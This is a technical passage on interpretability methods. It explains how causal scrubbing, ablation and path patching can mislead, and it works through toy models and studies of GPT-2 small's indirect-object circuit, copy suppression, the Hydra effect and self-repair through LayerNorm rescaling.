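and independent draws remove the covariance term. B and N each have a variance of 4 and their covariance is −4, so their sum has a variance of 0 in an ordinary run and 8 after independent draws. That extra variation is what gave {A} away. If the covariance is positive, independent draws make the sum vary less than it does in the real model. When the variation is harmful noise, the scrubbed model then does better than it should.

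For example, A could stay at 3*s* while two noise components replace B and N. Both write the same value, *e*, which is randomly +1 or −1 and independent of *s*. The margin is 5 or 1 with equal probability, and the log loss is 0.160. Under the hypothesis that only A matters, a shared draw gives the same two margins and the same loss. With independent draws, the two noise values disagree half the time and cancel. The margin is then 3 with probability 1/2, 5 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4. The loss falls to 0.104, and the hypothesis recovers 104% of the original loss.

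Four extra points can hide a real omission. Suppose the model has another component, C = 0.4*s*, that the hypothesis also misses. If the two noise components share an input and C takes a separate one, the hypothesis recovers about 97% of the loss, which is at least a hint that something is missing. If all three take independent inputs, it recovers 100%.

A researcher can produce this effect without finding any new components. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* considers an error term rewritten as the sum of two pieces. The rewrite doesn't change the model's output, so the method allows it. If the pieces are equal halves, drawing them independently halves the variance of the noise. With ten equal pieces, the variance would fall to a tenth.

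### The parenthesis checker

The developers encountered this problem in a small three-layer transformer trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. On their random test strings, it was 99.99% accurate, with a loss of 0.0003. Shuffling the labels gave a loss of 4.30.

A balanced string has as many opening as closing parentheses and never closes one that isn't open. The hypothesis was that one attention head in the last layer checks the second condition. The model does this by testing each position, working from the right-hand end of the string. The string fails the test at any position where the opening parentheses so far outnumber the closing ones.

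To scrub the head, the researchers replaced its input at each position with the input at the same position in another string, provided that both strings passed or both failed the test there. This procedure was strict because it made up to 40 independent replacements. Some inputs that passed the test at a position still carried other evidence that the string was unbalanced, and one could be enough to change the model's answer. If 5% of the permitted replacements were like this, a string with 40 positions would receive at least one of them 87% of the time. The hypothesis recovered 77% of the loss, and the model became heavily biased towards answering "unbalanced".

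The researchers then made the hypothesis more specific. The head's input at each position is a sum of terms from earlier layers, and they claimed that only three mattered: the outputs of the first attention layer and the first two MLPs. In one version, they took all three terms from one matching string and the remaining terms from a random string. In another, they took each of the three from its own matching string, so every position drew on four strings.

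| Source of the head's input at each position | Loss (± standard error) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| One string | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% |
| Two strings | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 81% |
| Four strings | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 84% |

Making a hypothesis more specific usually lowers its score. For the same model, *Causal scrubbing* reports 93% for the basic claim about which three heads matter and 72% once the researchers added detailed accounts of how those heads work. Here the score went up instead, probably because the misleading evidence was spread over several terms of the sum. Taking those terms from different strings, instead of all from one, sometimes diluted the evidence too much to change the answer.

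The rise from one string to four is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The step from one string to two is only about twice its standard error, so it is weaker evidence by itself. None of these scrubbed models predicts very well. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that always gave that probability would have a loss of 0.573, lower than any in the table.

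The researchers decided that the gains were not legitimate, because a hypothesis that allows the terms to come from different strings also allows them to come from the same string, and then it recovers only 77%. They had also tried a real improvement, a more accurate description of how the first attention layer counts parentheses, while still taking each position's input from one string. This also raised the score from 77% to 84%, with a loss of 0.68, so they could not tell from the score alone whether a gain came from a better description of the model or from a more favourable way of drawing the replacements.

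## Name movers, negative heads and backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small has attention heads that lower the score of the right answer, much like N in the three-component model. It also has heads that contribute little until a researcher removes other heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found both kinds while working out how the model completes the sentence about Mary and John.

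### The task and the circuit

The task is indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, so the next word should be "Mary". The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The right name got an average probability of only 49%, since many other words could come next.

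A simple rule solves the task: find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that's left. Wang and colleagues propose that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this rule. They number the heads by layer and then by position within the layer, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
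| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to detect that "John" has occurred before |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
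| Backup | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more once the name movers are gone |

There is good evidence for the main steps. When the researchers replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with activations from prompts in which the two names had traded roles, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". They also calculated each name mover's output as if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative heads, the name was among the five lowest-scoring tokens just as reliably.

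The rule also predicts when the model should fail. If "Mary" also occurs twice, dropping repeated names leaves no name to output. With an added sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead.

The circuit does not include the MLPs, which the researchers left intact when testing it. In a separate experiment, removing any one MLP after the first made little difference, but removing all eleven together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. A researcher who tested them only one at a time could have concluded that none of the eleven mattered.

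### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues removed heads by mean ablation. They took the averages from prompts with three different names, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and averaged within each template so that the grammar stayed the same. They had first used ordinary prompts, but every one of those repeats a name, so the averages preserved that information and the heads that detect the repetition seemed to matter very little.

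Since most classes contain several heads with the same function, the researchers wanted to know if they had missed any name movers. They knocked out all three at once and looked for other heads that wrote the answer. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4, a smaller drop than the 11% in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.

They then measured each head's direct effect again. Heads that had previously added a little to the logit difference were now the main contributors. The researchers kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class, and named them backup name movers. They say the cut-off was arbitrary but that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

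The eight backup heads have little in common in the undisturbed model. Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave like weaker name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 mostly copies "John", the wrong answer, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and pushes the output away from that name. A researcher looking for backup heads by their ordinary behaviour would probably have missed several.

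The two negative heads, which had been pushing the logit difference down, changed at the same time. Head 10.7 began to push it up, and the other pushed it down less. So the recovery came partly from this weaker negative effect and partly from heads that started to raise the logit difference.

These results come from mean ablation and don't fully carry over to resampling. The two methods should agree fairly well on a head's average direct effect. The head's output is one term in a sum, so if the final rescaling is fixed, averaging over many resampled values gives the same result as inserting their mean. The response of later heads is harder to predict. Their attention depends on a softmax, which is nonlinear, so their average response to many different names needn't equal their response to an average of those names. Resampling should therefore still show compensation, but the 5% figure may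 differ.

The evidence that originally identified the name movers and negative heads is stronger on this point because it uses real activations instead of averages. The researchers used path patching, which replaces what one component sends only along chosen paths, and they took each replacement from a single three-name prompt.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Wang and colleagues define three criteria for telling whether a circuit is finished, a question raised by the 5% result. They write *M* for the full model, *C* for the circuit and *F* for the mean logit difference when everything outside a given set of heads is knocked out.

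Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness asks whether the two still perform alike after the researcher removes the same heads from both. For every subset *K* of the circuit, the following gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

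If two heads can each perform the whole task, a circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful. Removing that head from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because only the model can still perform the task.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test, so the researchers sampled them in three ways. They removed random sets of heads, then whole classes, and in both cases the gaps were small. Then they built sets one head at a time in search of large gaps. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The paper lists four of the sets:

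| Heads removed | Classes |
|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8, 2.2 | Name mover, induction, previous token |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10, 8.6, 5.8, 4.11 | Name mover, negative, S-inhibition, induction, previous token |
| 10.7, 5.5, 2.2, 4.11 | Negative, induction, previous token |
| 9.9, 10.7, 11.10, 11.2, 3.0, 5.8, 2.2 | Name mover, negative, backup, duplicate token, induction, previous token |

Wang and colleagues found these sets hard to interpret because they mix so many classes of head, but all four include at least one induction head and one previous token head. This may be because the model has other ways to detect the repeated name that the circuit leaves out, though four sets are limited evidence.

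The search may also have missed worse sets. As printed in the appendix, it considers ten random heads at each step and picks the one whose removal most changes the *circuit's* score. The researchers compare the circuit with the model only afterwards, when they keep the sets with the largest gaps. If this is the search they ran, it didn't directly optimise the gap they wanted to maximise.

The researchers also tried a naive circuit with 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and no negative or backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so by this measure alone it is the better circuit.

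This is probably the same kind of cancellation that gave {A} a perfect score in the three-component model. The missing negative heads would roughly offset the missing backup heads and a few others.

The completeness test shows that the naive circuit is missing parts. Without the name movers, the naive circuit has no heads left that copy names, while the full model loses only 5%. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes also gave large gaps, with the model performing much better than the naive circuit. But under the step-by-step search, the gaps were about as large for the full circuit as for the naive one. The 13 extra heads clearly improved the circuit on the easier tests, but it's hard to say that they helped on the hardest one.

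Researchers could also disagree about whether backup heads belong in the circuit. Most backup heads hardly matter in an undisturbed run, so a circuit without them could be right if the goal is only to explain which heads produce the answer in that run. But a complete circuit must also predict how the model responds to damage.

### What each head adds

Minimality, the remaining criterion, asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head *v*, there should be some set *K* of other heads such that removing *v* as well makes a clear difference:

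$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set *K* is necessary because a head may appear useful only once its backups are removed. Wang and colleagues found a suitable set for every head, giving each head a score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 only just passed, with scores of 0.04 each.

The appendix lists the results of removing the name movers and then six of the backup heads, one after another. The list starts from a circuit score of 2.62, but the faithfulness result implies 3.10, so the listed figures are best compared only with each other.

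| Head removed next | Logit difference left in the circuit |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| 9.9 | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | 1.91 |
| 9.6 | 2.11 |
| 10.10 | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | 0.81 |

Removing head 9.6, a name mover, *raised* the score from 1.91 to 2.11, apparently because the other heads more than compensated for its loss. Head 9.6 still passes the minimality test, because the formula uses the absolute value of the change, so a rise counts the same as a fall.

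Head 11.2 mostly copies the wrong name in the undisturbed model, yet removing it at this late stage caused a drop of 0.42, more than removing either 9.9 or 10.0 did at the start. Its importance depends on what the researcher has already removed, so no single number can describe its contribution to the task.

The S-inhibition heads are much harder to replace. Removing all four cut the score from 2.62 to 0.24, a loss of 91%, compared with 19% for removing the three name movers. This is probably because the backup heads rely on the same signal as the name movers. They can take over the copying, but without the S-inhibition heads they cannot reliably select the right name to copy.

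The table also shows that removing negative head 10.7 alone raised the score to 3.27, removing negative head 11.10 alone raised it to 3.13, and removing both raised it to 4.07. The separate gains of 0.65 and 0.51 add up to 1.16, but the joint gain is 1.45. Head 11.10 seems to suppress the answer more strongly when 10.7 is missing, which hides part of the effect of removing 10.7. Self-repair can therefore also make a harmful head look less harmful than it is.

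Negative heads can hide the importance of heads from other classes. To measure the importance of induction heads 5.8 and 5.9 clearly, the researchers first removed both negative heads. Removing 5.9 then lowered the score from 4.07 to 3.33, and removing 5.8 lowered it to 3.83.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

Wang and colleagues guessed that negative heads let the model hedge, so that it pays a smaller penalty when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, looked at what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text and found a more specific mechanism. Their example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end in "war":

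1. Earlier layers predict "love", simply because the word has already appeared.
2. Head 10.7 reads this prediction from the residual stream and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes the opposite of "love" to the output, which lowers its score and leaves more probability for "war".

This is called copy suppression. A negative head can do it without identifying the indirect object. In the Mary and John prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier in the text, so head 10.7 attends to it and lowers its score. The prediction is correct here, and the suppression reduces the model's confidence in it without changing the answer.

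The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated what 10.7 would write if it attended to a single token, for every token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of them, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, it would attend most to that same token. Many of the tokens the head doesn't suppress are function words like "of" and "the", which a model gains little by copying.

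To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they deleted everything else it does. They kept only what the head took from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered the score of the token in question. They then compared the damage with that of replacing the head's entire direct effect by its mean:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

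Each *D* is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. The result was 76.9%, so copy suppression accounts for roughly three quarters of the head's direct effect on ordinary text.

The 76.9% figure depends a lot on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect using the net change in loss, but only 45% using the absolute change. Much of the effect can cancel across inputs in the net figure, because head 10.7 hurts on almost as many pieces of text as it helps. Many other late heads also scored above 50% on the same test, though none scored as high as head 10.7. The case for copy suppression is still strong, partly because the weights also support it, but 76.9% should not be read as a precise measure of understanding.

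### Why removing the name movers sets off a repair

Copy suppression explains why the negative heads have a weaker effect after the name movers are knocked out. The prediction of "Mary" is then weaker by the time it reaches head 10.7, so the head attends less to "Mary" and subtracts less from the name's score. This change doesn't require any mechanism for detecting that the name movers are missing.

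Unlike the negative heads, the backup heads attend less to "Mary" when the name movers write that name. Removing the name movers lifts this inhibition, so the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. This copying and the weaker suppression from the negative heads both raise the logit difference.

McDougall and colleagues estimated how much each component contributes to this recovery. If a later component *c* adds $x_c$ to the logit difference before the knockout and $y_c$ after it, its share is

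$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the components that come after the removed heads. As a made-up example, suppose a negative head goes from −1.5 to −0.5 and a backup head goes from 0.2 to 1.7. The total recovery is 2.5, and the negative head supplies 40% of it even though it is still doing harm.

In GPT-2 small, the two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the recovery. (The text describes knocking out all three name movers, but the plot's caption mentions only the two in layer 9.) A researcher who searched only for heads that turned positive after the knockout could have missed much of their contribution. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of the 39% to copy suppression, because the name movers control what the negative heads attend to on this task.

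They say that the account is incomplete. If the later heads responded only to the prediction of "Mary", removing the part of the signal that directly represents this prediction should have had a large effect on self-repair. It did not, so the heads must also be using other information that the name movers write.

The account still suggests that, in a resampling test, the choice of replacement prompt alone could switch the negative heads from harming performance to helping it. Suppose a researcher replaces the name movers' activations with ones from a prompt that has different names. The name movers might then write "Tom", which doesn't occur in the original prompt, so head 10.7 has no earlier "Tom" to attend to. If the replacement comes from a prompt in which John is the right answer, the name movers write "John" instead. Copy suppression would then lower the score of "John", the wrong answer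 in the original prompt, and offset some of the damage.

The two negative heads interact in a similar way on ordinary text. When 10.7 suppresses a token, the prediction is weaker by the time it reaches 11.10, which then has less to suppress. Removing 10.7 leaves 11.10 with more to suppress, so 11.10 partly compensates. McDougall and colleagues found that the route through 11.10 could account for up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss, although blocking it made surprisingly little difference to the KL divergence. This compensation fits the extra gain that Wang and colleagues measured when they removed both heads.

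It is less clear why models develop such heads. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout during training might have encouraged backup heads, since it rewards a model for coping with missing parts. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for that form of self-repair. The heads may form to correct overconfidence. Removing head 10.7's direct effect turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The heads may also form to stop naive copying, and the two explanations are compatible.

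Copy suppression also occurs in larger models, including Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but individual heads have weaker effects in them. On the indirect-object task, the Llama-2 models showed no clear division between heads that raise the right name's score and heads that lower it. The exact arrangement in GPT-2 small may therefore be unusual, even though self-repair occurs in other models.

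### Causal scrubbing of the circuit

Alexandre Variengien, who co-discovered the circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing at Redwood Research. Variengien kept the original prompt for the paths in the circuit and used a second prompt, with the same template but random names, for all other paths. This followed the design of *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, which uses one "other" input for all the resampled parts. Omitted components that cancel one another would therefore still have cancelled.

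In the first experiment, he let information pass freely through the MLPs, as the original circuit does. In the second, he specified more of the inputs to the early heads and kept only direct connections between heads inside the circuit.

| Test of the circuit | Mean logit difference | Share of the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation (Wang and colleagues) | 3.10 | 87% |
| Scrubbing, with MLPs free | 1.85 | 50% |
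| Scrubbing, with only direct connections | 0.83 | 22% |

The scores varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.1 in the first experiment, larger than the mean. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 0.2, so the average is reasonably reliable. But if the scores were roughly normally distributed, the scrubbed model would have ranked the wrong name higher on about a fifth of the prompts, compared with less than 1% for the original model. Variengien didn't know the cause but suspected that different names trigger different mechanisms.

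He gives two reasons for the drop from 87% to 50%. Resampling seems to do more damage than mean ablation on this task. Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it tests paths, while the faithfulness test only checks heads. In the faithfulness test, the induction heads keep their correct outputs, and any later head in the circuit can read them. The name movers can therefore get information directly from the induction heads. Causal scrubbing blocks this path because, in the proposed circuit, the information goes through the S-inhibition heads instead.

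Variengien concluded that the circuit was probably still one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the task, but that many other paths also matter. The results made him less confident in the explanation, but he did not seriously doubt the paper's claims. Buck Shlegeris was more critical in a later comment on *Causal scrubbing*, calling the results "mediocre" and saying that the project's negative findings had led the team to stop working on interpretability within a few months. Another commenter worried that the method is too strict about what counts as a real circuit.

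A scrubbing score of 50% is hard to reconcile with a complete explanation. It casts doubt on the claim that information travels mainly along the paths in the diagram, but it doesn't invalidate the evidence for the individual steps. For instance, the S-inhibition experiment still shows that those heads control which name the model gives the higher probability.

Variengien reports no separate scores for the negative and backup heads. The circuit he tested includes both groups, so the low score can't come from leaving them out, but missing connections to them could have contributed. Copy suppression depends on the negative heads reading what the name movers have written, and the backup heads read it too. If the hypothesis omitted those links, the later heads would have received name-mover outputs from the second prompt and behaved as if the name movers had failed, even though the name movers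 were still writing the right answer. This would have raised the logit difference, so the circuit's other paths might explain even less than 50% of the behaviour. Testing the circuit with and without these links would show whether they affected the score.

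## Self-repair after ablation and how it is measured

A two-component model is enough to show how self-repair misleads a resampling test. The right answer *s* is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. A primary component P and a backup K write

$$P = 3s, \qquad K = 0.7\,(3s - P)$$

and the model adds them up. K can read both *s* and P, and it supplies 70% of whatever P leaves out. In a normal run P leaves nothing out, so K writes 0 and the margin is 3.

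### Two wrong verdicts from one backup

Suppose a researcher resamples P, so that it writes 3*s′*, where *s′* is the answer to another input. The total becomes

$$3s' + 0.7\,(3s - 3s') = 2.1s + 0.9s'$$

Half the time the two answers agree and the margin stays at 3. Otherwise P writes −3*s*, K responds with 4.2*s*, and the margin is 1.2. The mean margin is therefore 2.1. Resampling P has an average direct effect of −3 but an average total effect of only −0.9.

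P supplies the entire answer in the normal run, but this result could lead the researcher to conclude that P is unimportant. Without P's information, the model keeps 70% of its margin and still gets every answer right. Its log loss rises only from 0.049 to 0.156, so the false claim recovers 93% of the loss.

Causal scrubbing is better at detecting the false claim in this case. It draws one random input for the P that feeds the output and another for the P that K reads, so K often corrects an error that the first P doesn't have. The margin is then 3, 7.2, −3 or 1.2 with equal probability. Accuracy falls to 75%, and the false claim recovers only 47% of the loss. But the mean margin is still 2.1, so a researcher who looked only at the mean would again see 70%.

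The other wrong verdict is on the hypothesis {P}, which includes everything that contributes to the answer in a normal run. K writes 0 on every input, so resampling it changes nothing and {P} keeps 100% of the margin. But {P} fails the completeness test by 2.1. When P is removed, the circuit is empty and its mean margin is 0, while the full model still has its backup and a mean margin of 2.1.

### The self-repair equation

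Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the total and direct effects:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution to that logit. If we use the margin instead of the logit, the two-component model gives −0.9 − (−3) = 2.1, which is what K adds on average.

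Self-repair can also be larger than the original contribution. If K's coefficient were 1.2 instead of 0.7, resampling P would raise the mean margin from 3 to 3.6, and self-repair would be 3.6. Self-repair can also be negative, which for a helpful head means that later components perform worse without it. Rushing and Nanda count this as downstream breakage.

The equation measures the size of the response but not its cause. Suppose we replace K with a component that erases part of what P writes:

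$$N = -0.7P$$

| | With the backup K | With the eraser N |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in the normal run | 3 | 0.9 |
| Mean margin after resampling P | 2.1 | 0 |
| Direct effect | −3 | −3 |
| Total effect | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Self-repair | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Share of the margin kept | 70% | 0% |

The self-repair is the same in the second model, but it occurs because N has less to erase, not because another component takes over from P. The total effect understates P's role in the normal run of the model with the backup. In the model with the eraser, the direct effect overstates P's role, because N erases 70% of what P writes before it reaches the output. A researcher who knows only that self-repair is 2.1 can't tell which of the two measurements to trust.

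### Layers of Chinchilla 7B

Both patterns appeared in an early study of a larger model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts for facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and tracked the logit of the model's top-ranked token.

They measured the direct and total effects of each attention layer and MLP. For the total effect, they resampled the whole layer, using activations from 15 other prompts. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since resampling a layer might also disrupt later layers. In most layers and on most prompts it was smaller, and the two measures agreed well only near the end of the network.

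To find out what made up the difference, they went through three steps for each layer:

1. Run the prompt normally and record every layer's direct effect.
2. Resample one layer and let all later layers recompute.
3. Record the direct effects again and compare.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues resampled attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Many of the late MLPs lowered the top token's score in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation. Attention layer 20 therefore behaved like K, and these MLPs behaved like N.

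The model had no dropout in training, so backup behaviour doesn't depend on dropout any more than copy suppression does.

McGrath and colleagues then added up the changes in all later layers and compared the sum with the direct effect of the layer they had removed. The response was strongest for the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Repair was incomplete, on average, for every layer after the 13th.

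At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response. This measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the lost effect it restored. If the response always restored exactly 10%, the direct effect would still explain 100% of the variance. Repair was most predictable at layer 23, but almost all of it came from MLPs erasing less, not from other components taking over for the ablated one. Attention layers played a larger part after ablations earlier in the network.

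### Single heads on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and used only factual prompts, so it wasn't clear whether smaller ablations on ordinary text would have the same result. Rushing and Nanda tested this by resampling one attention head at a time in several sizes of Pythia (a family of open research models), GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. They used up to a million tokens of general text per model, took the replacement activations from unrelated passages, and measured the logit of the token that came next in the text.

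Most heads contribute noticeably on only a few tokens, so the analysis focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete, so removing a head still lowered the logit somewhat.

Rushing and Nanda give no overall percentage for the amount of repair. It varied too much between heads for a simple rule such as "70% for all late heads" to hold. It also varied widely between tokens for the same head, even for two heads in Pythia-410M that showed clear self-repair on average. On some tokens the model overcorrected, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For other heads, including one with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. As with average loss, too much repair on some tokens can offset too little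 on others in an average.

According to Rushing and Nanda, self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem. A circuit search only needs to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair. This argument is reasonable for the most important heads, but self-repair could put borderline heads on the wrong side of the cut-off. On narrow tasks, self-repair can be nearly complete, as with the name movers in GPT-2 small.

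Unexpectedly, even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Attention and MLP run in parallel in each Pythia layer, so no attention head or MLP comes after these heads. Only the final normalisation could have responded to their ablation.

### How the final LayerNorm repairs a loss

Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. This step is part of LayerNorm or, in many newer models, a simpler variant called RMSNorm. Calculations of direct effects hold *S* fixed, but in a real run *S* changes with the stream.

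Take a stream of just two numbers, (4, 3), where the first is the evidence for the right token. Its length is 5. Let the logit be ten times the first number after division by the length, which gives 10 × 4/5 = 8. One head wrote (1, 0), so its direct effect at the original scale is 10 × 1/5 = 2. Suppose the resampled head writes nothing relevant:

1. The stream becomes (3, 3).
2. Its length falls from 5 to 4.24.
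3. The logit becomes 10 × 3/4.24 = 7.07.

The logit falls by 0.93 instead of 2. Dividing by a smaller number makes up for 54% of the loss, even though no other component changes its output.

Rushing and Nanda derive the general formula for a head with nothing after it but the final LayerNorm:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

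where *S′* is the scale after the ablation. The first term is the gain from amplifying the original logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, also amplified. In the example they are 1.43 and −2.36.

In real models the scale often changes by only a few per cent, but the logit can be many times larger than one head's direct effect. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 1 and a ratio *S*/*S′* of 1.02, the logit falls by 0.82 instead of 1, so a 2% change in scale repairs 18% of the loss.

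The scale tends to shrink because a useful head often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, especially when several components predict the same token, and a replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to point that way. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effects were largest, the scale shrank on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been helping. Resampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, so Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing the scale during the ablation too.

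Rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, apart from a fixed bias, so it mainly affects how confident the model is, not which token it prefers. It can raise the mean logit difference after an ablation, but it can't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

### What the 30% figure means

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. For each token, they divided the repair from rescaling by the head's direct effect, then clipped the result to between 0% and 100%. Without clipping, a few extreme values dominated the average.

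The limits can also turn noise into apparent repair. If the true share were 60% on half the tokens and −60% on the other half, the average would be zero, but setting the negative values to zero would raise it to 30%. The paper says the figure is best read as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement. The figure is also a share of the direct effect, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of the self-repair. If total self-repair were 60% of the direct effect, a figure of 30% would mean that rescaling accounted for half of the self-repair.

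Whether rescaling counts as self-repair depends on how the researcher defines the direct effect. In the example with the stream (4, 3), the direct effect is −2 if *S* stays fixed, which leaves 1.07 of repair. If the direct effect includes the change in *S*, it is −0.93 and there is no repair.

This choice makes a large difference. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the two definitions across the attention heads of a GPT-2 model. The fixed-scale estimate differed from the true direct effect by 49% on average (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). In a version of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, the two definitions agreed exactly.

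The same problem affects methods that estimate importance from gradients instead of ablating each component separately. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that ordinary gradients include the compensation from rescaling and so understate a component's importance. To correct this, it treats the scale as a constant when computing the gradients.

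### Neurons that stop erasing

The other mechanism that Rushing and Nanda describe resembles copy suppression, but it occurs in single MLP neurons instead of attention heads. Some neurons lower the score of a token that an earlier head supports, and they lower it less when a researcher resamples that head. Rushing and Nanda call the normal behaviour erasure and the change after ablation anti-erasure. They tested this with a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They took the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer repaired the most, and for each one they picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's score in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation. An MLP layer's output is the sum of the outputs of thousands of neurons, and this layer's total almost always raised the correct token's score, so measuring only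 the total would have hidden the erasure.

A few neurons can have large effects. On more than 40% of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect.

This evidence should be read with some caution because the researchers chose the top neuron on each token after seeing the results. Among thousands of neurons, some would appear to repair a lot even if their changes were random. Rushing and Nanda also found that about 40% of the neurons changed noticeably and that many of these changes cancelled out, so the changes in the top few neurons can add up to more than the whole repair while others undo part of it. Chance is a less likely explanation because the top neurons usually had negative effects before the ablation, but in Llama-7B this was true on average only of the very top neuron.

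The repairing neurons also changed from one prompt to the next. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens. A researcher therefore can't complete a circuit just by adding the repairing neurons found on a few prompts.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the repair in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, into separate sources. The experiment uses the indirect-object task and removes the heads that copy the right name. If nothing responded, the logit difference would fall by *D*. It actually falls by *H*, and the paper splits the gap into three parts:

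$$D - H = R + B + N$$

*R* is the gain from copy-suppression heads that now subtract less, *B* is the net response of the backups, and *N* (not the eraser above) is the effect of the final normalisation. In a made-up example, a loss of 3 shrinks to 1 because *R* is 0.8, *B* is 0.9 and *N* is 0.3. Reporting these three terms is more informative than reporting only a self-repair score of 2, because it separates reduced suppression from components that take over. But opposite changes among the backups can still cancel within *B*.

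### Why later layers might respond

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components, which would favor models with backups. Without such a benefit, backups would seem wasteful, since ablations never occur in ordinary use.

Rushing and Nanda discuss another possible explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer updates the residual stream to reduce the error remaining in the model's current estimate of the answer. If one head doesn't correct an error, a later head still can. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the model normally works.

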